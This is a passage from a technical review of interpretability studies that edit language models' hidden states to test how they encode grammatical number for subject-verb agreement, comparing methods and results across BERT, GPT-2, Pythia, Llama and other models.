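| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

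AlterRep worked best at α = 0.1, which leaves each coordinate on the side of the new number at a tenth of its original size. This is equivalent to 1.1 in Hao and Linzen's formula, far below the 5 in their main experiment. A mild reversal can therefore be enough to change a probe's prediction in the last layer, with less risk of producing unnatural states.

More complete and reliable edits generally had a larger effect on the verb. BERT chose the correct verb form in 98.6% of sentences before any edit, and AlterRep lowered its accuracy to almost zero at most strengths. The gradient edits could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they also disturbed the other noun's number more. So the size of the effect on the verb is a poor guide to whether an edit changed only what it was meant to change.

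Gradient edits performed best in layers 1 to 9, and FGSM and PGD achieved the best result of any layer in layer 4. These BERT results come from an early 2025 version of the study. After further tests on GPT-2 and three Pythia models, Canby and colleagues concluded in the version published in December 2025 that nonlinear edits are "almost always more reliable" than linear ones.

Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its early and middle layers. They may be right, but their scores measure what probes can detect at the masked verb, not what BERT uses there. The gradient edits score highest mainly in layers where, as Lasri and colleagues found, BERT hardly depends on the masked verb's own hidden state. Comparing the methods at the subject noun would better test how BERT encodes the number information it uses in early layers.

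The selectivity score also covers only one other property, the nearby noun's number, so it would not detect an edit that changed tense or the identity of the subject. Hao and Linzen's perplexity check on other words covers more properties but measures each less directly.

### Do low removal scores reflect bad removals?

INLP and AlterRep used the same trained probes, but INLP's completeness was 0.33 and AlterRep's was 1.00. Canby and colleagues think the problem may be the idea of removing number. If an experimenter reverses the subject's number in "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the result should resemble the hidden state for "The boys with the keys ___ the door". But there is no corresponding English sentence in which "boy" has no number. The validation probes were not trained on states without number, so their output for such a state may be unreliable.

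INLP is also partly responsible, because it moves coordinates to zero. In the earlier example, with means of 5 and 1, this left every state with a singular probability of 0.05. Completeness there would be only 0.10, whereas moving the coordinates to the midpoint would give 1.

Another likely cause of the low score is nonlinearly encoded number information, which linear methods cannot remove. The validation probes in the main results were nonlinear. When Canby and colleagues used linear probes instead, the completeness of INLP and RLACE rose, as expected if some of the remaining information is nonlinear. The model's later layers could also use that information, so in this respect the low score reflects a real limitation of linear removal.

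The completeness formula may penalise a perfect removal. About 70% of the subjects are singular, including in the validation probes' training data, so a probe with no information about a sentence might give singular a probability of 0.7, which would make completeness 0.6. Canby and colleagues prefer 0.5 as the target because a model that does not encode number should not favour either value. The lack of numberless sentences matters most here, because no natural example can show which output is right. Nouns such as "sheep" might help. "The sheep" can be singular or plural, so its hidden states would provide a rough comparison, although a model could still represent it as one or the other.

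Two changes to the experiment would clarify the cause. The first is to replace INLP with LEACE or with mean projection to the midpoint, neither of which Canby and colleagues tested. The second is to train a new probe on the edited states. If the new probe cannot recover number but the old one still classifies the states as plural with high confidence, the edit has removed number but left the states away from the midpoint between singular and plural. If the new probe can recover number, the removal is incomplete.

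### Following the model's own verb preference

Khorasani and colleagues use the completeness and selectivity scores to test HDMI (hidden-state driven margin intervention), their 2026 method based on the model's own verb preference. To change "is" to "are", it raises the margin

m(h) = logit(are) − logit(is)

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it converts the scores to probabilities. HDMI repeatedly adds the gradient of this margin to the hidden state, usually at the last layer. The experiments used 30 steps of size 1. At the last layer the gradient is the same at every step, so the 30 steps are equivalent to a single step of size 30.

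The margin includes "is" because an edit chosen only to raise the score for "are" can raise the score for "is" even more. If the output weights for "is" were exactly twice those for "are", for example, the score for "is" would rise twice as much. On the Wikipedia sentences, completeness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.94 with the full margin and 0.74 when Khorasani and colleagues raised only the target verb's score. Selectivity was 0.81 in both cases.

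The table compares HDMI with two methods that need probes. The first three score columns are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the last three for Pythia-70M. C, S and R stand for completeness, selectivity and reliability.

| Sentences | Method | Llama C | Llama S | Llama R | Pythia C | Pythia S | Pythia R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
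| | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Templates with a prepositional phrase | HDMI | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| | FGSM | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

HDMI has the highest reliability on both sets of sentences and in both models. Its lead in Pythia-70M is partly due to the other methods' weak probes, which were only about 70% accurate on some tasks. AlterRep scored 0.50 for completeness on the templates, the same score it would get by giving every sentence the same number, so it may not have reversed number at all.

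On templates with a relative clause, such as "The guard that the customers hated", HDMI scored a perfect 1.00 on everything. Its selectivity score there means very little, because the property that should stay the same is the type of the last preposition before the verb, and these sentences have no prepositions. The property never varies, so all the methods scored 1.00 on selectivity. The Wikipedia results are more informative because the property that should stay the same there is the number of a nearby noun.

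Khorasani and colleagues took these scores only from validation probes and did not measure how often the verb changed. At the last layer, though, a successful change of verb would hardly have been surprising.

### Why the final layer is an easy test

In most left-to-right models, each logit is a linear function of the final hidden state, after any rescaling. The model multiplies the state by a vector of output weights for each word and adds a constant. With weights w_are and w_is, the margin is

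m(h) = d·h + c, where d = w_are − w_is

For positive t, adding t times d to the state raises the margin by t‖d‖², so a large enough t always makes the logit for "are" higher than the logit for "is". For example, let w_are = (1, 2), w_is = (2, 0) and h = (3, 1), with no constants. The logits are 5 for "are" and 6 for "is". Here d = w_are − w_is = (−1, 2), and adding 0.3 times d to h gives (2.7, 1.6). The logits are now 5.9 for "are" and 5.4 for "is", so "are" has the higher logit.

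This calculation doesn't depend on grammar. It works for any two words with different output weights, including "dog" and "give", even in an untrained model. A final-layer direction that switches the verb therefore exists because of how the output is calculated, and finding one gives no information about how the model determined that the subject was singular.

HDMI's completeness scores show slightly more than this, because the calculation does not guarantee that a probe will detect the new number. But in the last layer before the verb, a number probe can do well just by detecting which verb form the model is about to produce, so it would not be surprising if the probe's output changed along with the verb preference.

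Directions from labelled data face a similar problem. If a model usually gets agreement right, the margin is positive on average after plural subjects and negative after singular ones. Because the margin is linear, the difference between the two averages equals

d·(μ_plural − μ_singular)

The average margin in favor of the plural verb must be higher for plural subjects than for singular ones, so moving a final-layer state far enough from the singular mean toward the plural mean, and beyond it if necessary, always switches the verb. Suppose the average margin is 4 for plural subjects and −4 for singular ones. Adding the full mean difference to a typical singular state changes its margin from −4 to 4. The success of this edit therefore follows from the model's good agreement accuracy, which the experimenter already knew.

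Guerner and colleagues' success in controlling English verbs is weaker evidence because they edited the hidden state that directly determines the next word. Their information measures still help describe what that state contains, but they do not show how the model carried number there from the subject.

The argument does not apply strictly to BERT, because its output head passes the final state through an extra nonlinear layer before scoring the words. A direction that works for one state could therefore fail for another, so AlterRep's success in BERT's final layer and Hao and Linzen's reversal at layer 12 were not mathematically certain. But the output head processes each position separately and cannot get any more information from the subject, so these experiments still test only the last step from a hidden state to a verb.

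Edits at the subject noun in earlier layers are a stronger test, because the model still has to carry the new number to the verb.

### What to check before interpreting a result

- Read number from the edited states with a separate validation probe, trained on data where number does not correlate with nearby nouns. If this probe still reads the old number, an unchanged verb is no evidence that the model ignores number.
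- After a removal, train a new probe on the edited states as well. If it recovers number, the removal is incomplete. If it fails but the old probe reads the same number in every sentence, the edit has probably pushed all the states to one side, and the model may choose one verb form every time.
- Read other properties, such as tense and the number of the noun before the verb. If these change, they could be the cause of the verb errors.
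- Try the edit where number should hardly matter, as Kumar and colleagues did with their clean classifiers. One option is the choice between "walked" and "talked", which do not change with the subject's number. If the model's preferences shift substantially, the edit has damaged something else. Random-direction controls and perplexity on other words can help show how general the damage is.
- Compare the edit with a swap of the whole hidden state. If only the single direction has an effect, the result may be a patching illusion.
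- Repeat the edit in earlier layers and at the subject. If it works only in the final layer, it can control the verb, but it does not show how the model gets number from the subject.

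## Repeating the test on newer models, other languages and invented words

The best-known experiments on BERT, a masked model, used English sentences and nouns that appeared many times in its training data. Since 2024, researchers have run similar tests on left-to-right models, with Spanish sentences and with invented nouns. Most of these experiments make their edits at the last token before the verb, so they are closer to Hao and Linzen's reversal at BERT's masked verb than to the same paper's edits at the subject.

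### One direction in six models

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* covers models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. It uses 1,200 prompts, half of them with singular subjects. The attractor always has the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". Half of the prompts serve to find a direction and the other half to test it. The measure of behaviour is a margin over four verb forms:

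f = logit(are) + logit(were) − logit(is) − logit(was)

The method looks for directions along which the hidden states vary and to which the margin is also sensitive:

1. Store the last token's hidden state for each prompt and subtract the overall mean μ. These vectors are the rows of a matrix H.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to each of these states. The gradients are the rows of a matrix J.
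3. Calculate HJᵀ, a table of how strongly each state lines up with each gradient, and use a singular value decomposition to find u, the pattern across prompts that accounts for most of it.
4. Scale Hᵀu to length 1. This is the direction q.

If the gradient were the same vector g for every prompt, q would point along Σg, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. The direction therefore depends on both how the states vary and which changes in them affect the verb preference.

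One direction was enough in every model. In five of the six, the second direction was between 1/40 and 1/531 as strong as the first, measured by squared singular values. But the chosen layers are all close to the output, where the gradient may hardly differ between prompts, and a constant gradient can only produce one direction. In GPT-2 Large, the chosen state determines the logits linearly, so the result had to be one-dimensional.

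The study then kept only the coordinate along q, removed it, or reversed it by reflecting it around the mean.

Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a plural prompt has a higher margin than a singular one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0.5 means no relation and 0 means a complete reversal.

| Model | Layer edited | No edit | Only q kept | q removed | q reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
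| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

The reversal worked in all six models. For "The key next to the cabinets", it lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

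Deleting number should bring the AUC to about 0.5, but it fell to between 0.10 and 0.24, which means that the models mostly favoured the wrong form. The edit may delete the subject's number but leave the attractor's. The model would then match the verb to the attractor, whose number always differs from the subject's in these prompts.

Another possible reason is that q depends partly on the gradient, as a DAS direction does. In the earlier DAS example with an angle of 60 degrees, removing the best single direction would leave −0.25 of the maximum effect (0.5 − 0.75), which is a weak preference for the wrong verb.

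Using only opposite-number attractors also means that q could encode the attractor's number as easily as the subject's, since each determines the other. The study avoids this problem when it compares q with other directions, because it uses prompts in which the two nouns' numbers vary independently. On those prompts, q was still sufficient and necessary for agreement. A direction taken from the verbs' output weights was sufficient but not necessary, and the direction of greatest variation failed at least one of the two tests. The mean difference, which is simpler to compute, was nearly the same direction as q, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92.

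The more serious limitation is how late the edit comes. In GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2 it comes at the end, where a direction that switches the verb is almost certain to exist, and in the other four models it comes one to four layers earlier. Edits in early layers had little effect, but we would expect that if the subject's number had not yet reached the last token. The study is good evidence that the reversal at the verb's position works in much larger models than BERT, but it did not test whether changing "key" to plural in an early layer would also change the verb.

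The study also compared the prompts' coordinates along q between models. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. High correlations are not very surprising, because any two directions that track number would correlate on these prompts. But the correlations stayed positive after the study controlled for the grammatical number of both nouns, so the models are also somewhat similar in which prompts they represent as more strongly plural.

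### Reversing number while a model writes

A model that generates text has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. To test reversal under these conditions, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* applies the reflection with an adjustable strength s:

h′ = h − 2s[(h − μ)·q]q

At each new token, the procedure first runs the model without an edit and adds up the probabilities of "is", "are", "was" and "were". If the total is low, the next word is probably not one of these verbs, and the model continues normally. Otherwise, the procedure makes a small trial edit to measure how fast the preference between singular and plural changes with s. It then makes the real edit at a strength that should be just enough to reverse the preference.

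All six models produced agreement errors. GPT-2 Medium continued a line from the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal", and Llama-3.1 wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides".

The first error adds little to the earlier results, because the procedure sets s so that "is" overtakes "are". The second is more informative because neither "has" nor "have" was used to find the direction or set its strength. The direction must therefore affect more than the four verbs in the margin. The study illustrates this with selected passages and gives no error rate, so it is unclear how reliably the effect extends to other verbs.

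### An English direction in Spanish sentences

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* took its direction from the output of a single attention head in Gemma 2B. To find the head, it copied the activity of one component at a time from one sentence into another, using pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". At the last token, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs. The direction is the one along which this head's output varies most across 50 English examples (the first principal component).

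The first principal component of this head's output clearly separated singular from plural subjects in both English and Spanish. Principal components of whole hidden states did very badly in CausalGym, but this head's output is much more specialised.

The Spanish test used sentences like "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"). The experimenters scaled the English direction to the length of the head's output, then added it to that output or subtracted it. On average, adding the direction made the model favour plural verbs for singular subjects, and subtracting it made the model favour singular verbs for plural subjects. The study reports average logit differences, so it does not show how many individual sentences changed.

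In Spanish, the article "el" and the verb "ayudó" also show that the subject is singular. Redundant cues like these made Hao and Linzen's edits at the subject ineffective. Here the edit comes after the attention head has gathered information from the earlier words, so information about the original number has fewer ways to bypass it.

The study has few controls. In the one example with a full list of likely next words, the plural verbs "son" and "eran" replaced the singular "era", "es" and "fue", while common words such as "de" and "en" stayed near the top. This suggests that the edit did not disrupt the model much. The study does not compare the direction with random ones of the same length, which would be useful because almost any edit shifts the verb preference a little, and a random one would shift it the predicted way half the time.

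After the head, a neuron in layer 13 promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative, in both languages. Another neuron, in layer 17, activates only after plural subjects and promotes plural verb forms in several languages other than English. Gemma 2B therefore seems to use a shared signal for number and then some language-specific components to choose the word. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* found a similar overlap in Pythia-70m, where an output feature for English plural verbs also promotes the French "sont", the Portuguese "são" and the Italian "hanno".

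English and Spanish are fairly similar, so this result may not extend to less similar languages. For each language it studied, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* identified the 1% of individual hidden-state values in Gemma-3-4B that differ most between sentences with correct and incorrect subject-verb agreement, then counted how many each pair of languages shared. Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72%, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages, the overlap was greater for languages with more similar syntax (rank correlation 0.46). These results are correlational and concern individual values, so they do not rule out a shared direction spread over many values. Even so, these results and Guerner and colleagues' failure to control grammatical gender in French are good reasons to test each new language pair separately.

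### Nouns the model had never met

A direction that works on familiar nouns might depend on what the model has memorised about each one, such as that "dogs" goes with "are", rather than on a general encoding of plural. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* tests this by teaching two new nouns to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text.

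The experimenters added one new token for the singular noun and one for the plural. Each noun is a single token, so the model has no access to an "-s" ending. The starting vectors were drawn at random around an average taken from equal numbers of familiar singular and plural nouns. Training changed only these two vectors.

In one condition, the model had to learn number from pictures of one or two imaginary creatures. Their captions, such as "Look at the [wug]" and "Look at the [wugs]", were identical apart from the new token. In the other condition, the model had to learn number from text alone, with clues such as "one", "several", "was" and "were". Each noun had 15 training examples, and the experimenters repeated the training from 50 random starts.

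After learning from pictures, the 2B model chose the correct verb form in 74.4% of test sentences. Accuracy was 67.4% with another imaginary creature and 69.5% with pink blobs. These scores were lower than those for real nouns and fell with more attractors, but they were above chance in every condition.

The new vectors also moved in the expected directions. The experimenters measured their positions along the difference between the mean vectors of 500 singular and 500 plural real nouns. After training on pictures, the singular noun moved 0.164 toward the singular side and the plural noun moved 0.118 toward the plural side. After training on text, they moved 0.088 and 0.051. Training therefore placed the new nouns on an axis the model already used, even when nothing in the captions distinguished singular from plural.

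The experimenters found the directions for their interventions using real nouns, before the model learned the new ones. They used DAS, a linear probe and the mean difference. They also tried attribution patching, which uses gradients to pick individual components to swap. They edited the last token before the verb in several layers and chose the layer that worked best on real nouns. The score was the log-odds measure from CausalGym, where 0 means no effect.

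The directions carried over to the new nouns. Scores were generally above 0 for all four methods, though somewhat lower in the 4B model. Across both models, there was no significant difference between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text (p = 0.65), though this does not prove the effects are equal.

However, two of the four methods provide weaker evidence. The edits based on the probe and the mean difference add a fixed vector of length 50, toward plural in singular sentences and toward singular in plural ones. Adding this vector could change the verb preference even if the model had learned nothing about the new noun's number.

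DAS swaps coordinates between two sentences, so the swap would do nothing if the model encoded the two new nouns identically. The same is true of attribution patching, which also copies values from one sentence to the other. The success of these two methods is therefore the best evidence that the model connects new nouns to its existing encoding of number. It also makes it unlikely that the DAS direction works only by identifying particular nouns from its training data.

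### Is singular just the absence of plural?

A reversal treats singular and plural as two values of one variable, either of which can replace the other. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* challenges this with evidence that singular is the default. It searched the starting word vectors of three models for features that affect verb number and found only one that marks singular nouns, in Llama-3.1-8b.

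The earlier figures for lowering and raising each model's strongest plural feature came from subjects followed by a prepositional phrase. The table gives the results for the same features in sentences with a relative clause, again as the fraction of the way the verb preference moved to the opposite number. The measure combines 367 verb pairs rather than relying on "is" and "are" alone. The next verb agrees with "men" after "The men that the dog sees" and with "dog" after "The men that the dog".

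| Model | Main verb: plural feature lowered | Main verb: plural feature raised | Verb in the clause: plural feature lowered | Verb in the clause: plural feature raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 64% | 21% | 74% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 56% | 26% | 110% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 46% | 69% | 88% | 96% |

All three models have few singular features, but as before, lowering the feature has a larger effect than raising it in Pythia and Gemma, while the reverse is true in Llama.

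If a model treats singular as the default and encodes it at 0, Hao and Linzen's reversal could fail on singular states, because mirroring a state at 0 leaves it unchanged. BERT's singular states at layer 8 cannot have been at 0, since its accuracy fell to 15.4% there. Reflecting states around the midpoint, as in the six-model study, works whether or not singular is encoded at 0.

The position of zero means little by itself. Values of 0 and 4 carry the same information as values of −2 and 2, because later layers can add or subtract a constant. The claim that singular is the default has to be about what the model does when evidence for plural is weak or missing.

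Suppose a coordinate x runs from 0 for singular to 1 for plural, and a later neuron promotes plural verbs with strength max(0, x − 0.6). At x = 1, the strength is 0.4. Lowering x from 1 to 0.7 reduces it to 0.1, which is 75% of the way to the singular value. Raising x by the same amount, from 0 to 0.3, has no effect. The encoding is linear, but the model produces singular verbs unless the evidence for plural is strong. In a model with a lower threshold, raising x could have the larger effect, as it does in Llama.

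### Separating a real asymmetry from an artefact

A sparse autoencoder could fail to find singular features even if the model treated singular and plural evenly. The autoencoder rebuilds each vector from a constant and a limited number of features, and its training discourages negative feature values. If a general noun feature already includes the typical singular value, only plural nouns need a number feature. Separate singular and plural features would require one for every noun. Because singular subjects are more common in ordinary text, treating singular as the default uses the fewest features. The shortage of singular features is therefore weak evidence that the model itself treats singular and plural unevenly.

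In Pythia-70m, eight plural features affected the main verb after a relative clause. The effects of lowering them one at a time add up to 360%, while the effects of raising them add up to 79%. The study suggests that its autoencoders may have split some single features into near-duplicates, which would explain a total above 100%. But near-duplicates should inflate both totals, so splitting alone cannot explain the gap between them.

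The scoring might contribute to it, because the measure penalises edits that change the total probability of a verb pair or of all the verbs in the set. If adding a plural mark to a singular noun disturbs the model more than removing one from a plural noun, the penalty would hide part of the effect of adding the mark.

The most direct test would leave out both the autoencoder and the penalties. An experimenter could move the hidden state in small steps from a singular noun to its plural, such as from "key" to "keys", and record the verb preference at each step. If the preference is halfway between its two end values near the midpoint, the model treats singular and plural evenly. If that happens only close to "keys", the hidden state must be strongly plural before the model favors a plural verb, and the asymmetry is real.

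Retraining the autoencoders on text with equal numbers of singular and plural nouns would test the other explanation. If singular features then appeared, the training data would explain their earlier absence. It would also help to remove number information by moving activations to the midpoint between singular and plural, and to score singular and plural subjects separately.

Pythia-70m's unedited behaviour provides some evidence that the asymmetry is real. In a sentence that starts with "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb has to agree with "minister". A plural first noun disrupts agreement with a singular "minister" more than a singular first noun disrupts agreement with a plural "ministers". The asymmetry therefore probably does not come only from the autoencoder, although one small model is limited evidence about language models in general.

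### Graded properties and other kinds of agreement

Researchers can already edit a property by degrees. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) studied how strongly 22 verbs favour "gave a book to her" over "gave her a book". They worked mainly with Llama-2-13B, and used vectors that push the model toward repeating a sentence structure it has just seen. They used regression to find a direction for verb bias in these vectors. To set the bias to a chosen value, they moved a vector along that direction just far enough for the regression to give that value. For number, the equivalent would be to set the coordinate along b to any chosen value, just as removal can set it to the midpoint.

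Normally, vectors from verbs with a stronger bias toward the "to" structure made the model more likely to use that structure in the next sentence. This relationship reversed when Zhou and colleagues replaced each bias p with 1 − p, and almost disappeared when they gave all the verbs the same extreme bias. The method therefore extends beyond properties with two values, and would suit the gradual test of "key" and "keys". These results don't show whether models encode number itself by degrees.

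Nouns also agree in number with words like "this" and "these", and with "itself" and "themselves". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compared the top 1% of hidden-state values for 67 English grammatical patterns in seven models. Different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23% of these values on average, while agreement patterns shared 6 to 8% with other patterns. Setting a pattern's values to zero lowered accuracy on that pattern by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random values. Across the models, the average drop ranged from less than 1 point in a DeepSeek model to 21 in Gemma.

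The selected values respond to grammatical errors in general, so their overlap does not show that one number direction controls all these choices. An experimenter could test this by reversing the number encoded at "key" in an early layer and checking whether the model then gives "themselves" a higher probability than "itself", as well as "are" a higher probability than "is".
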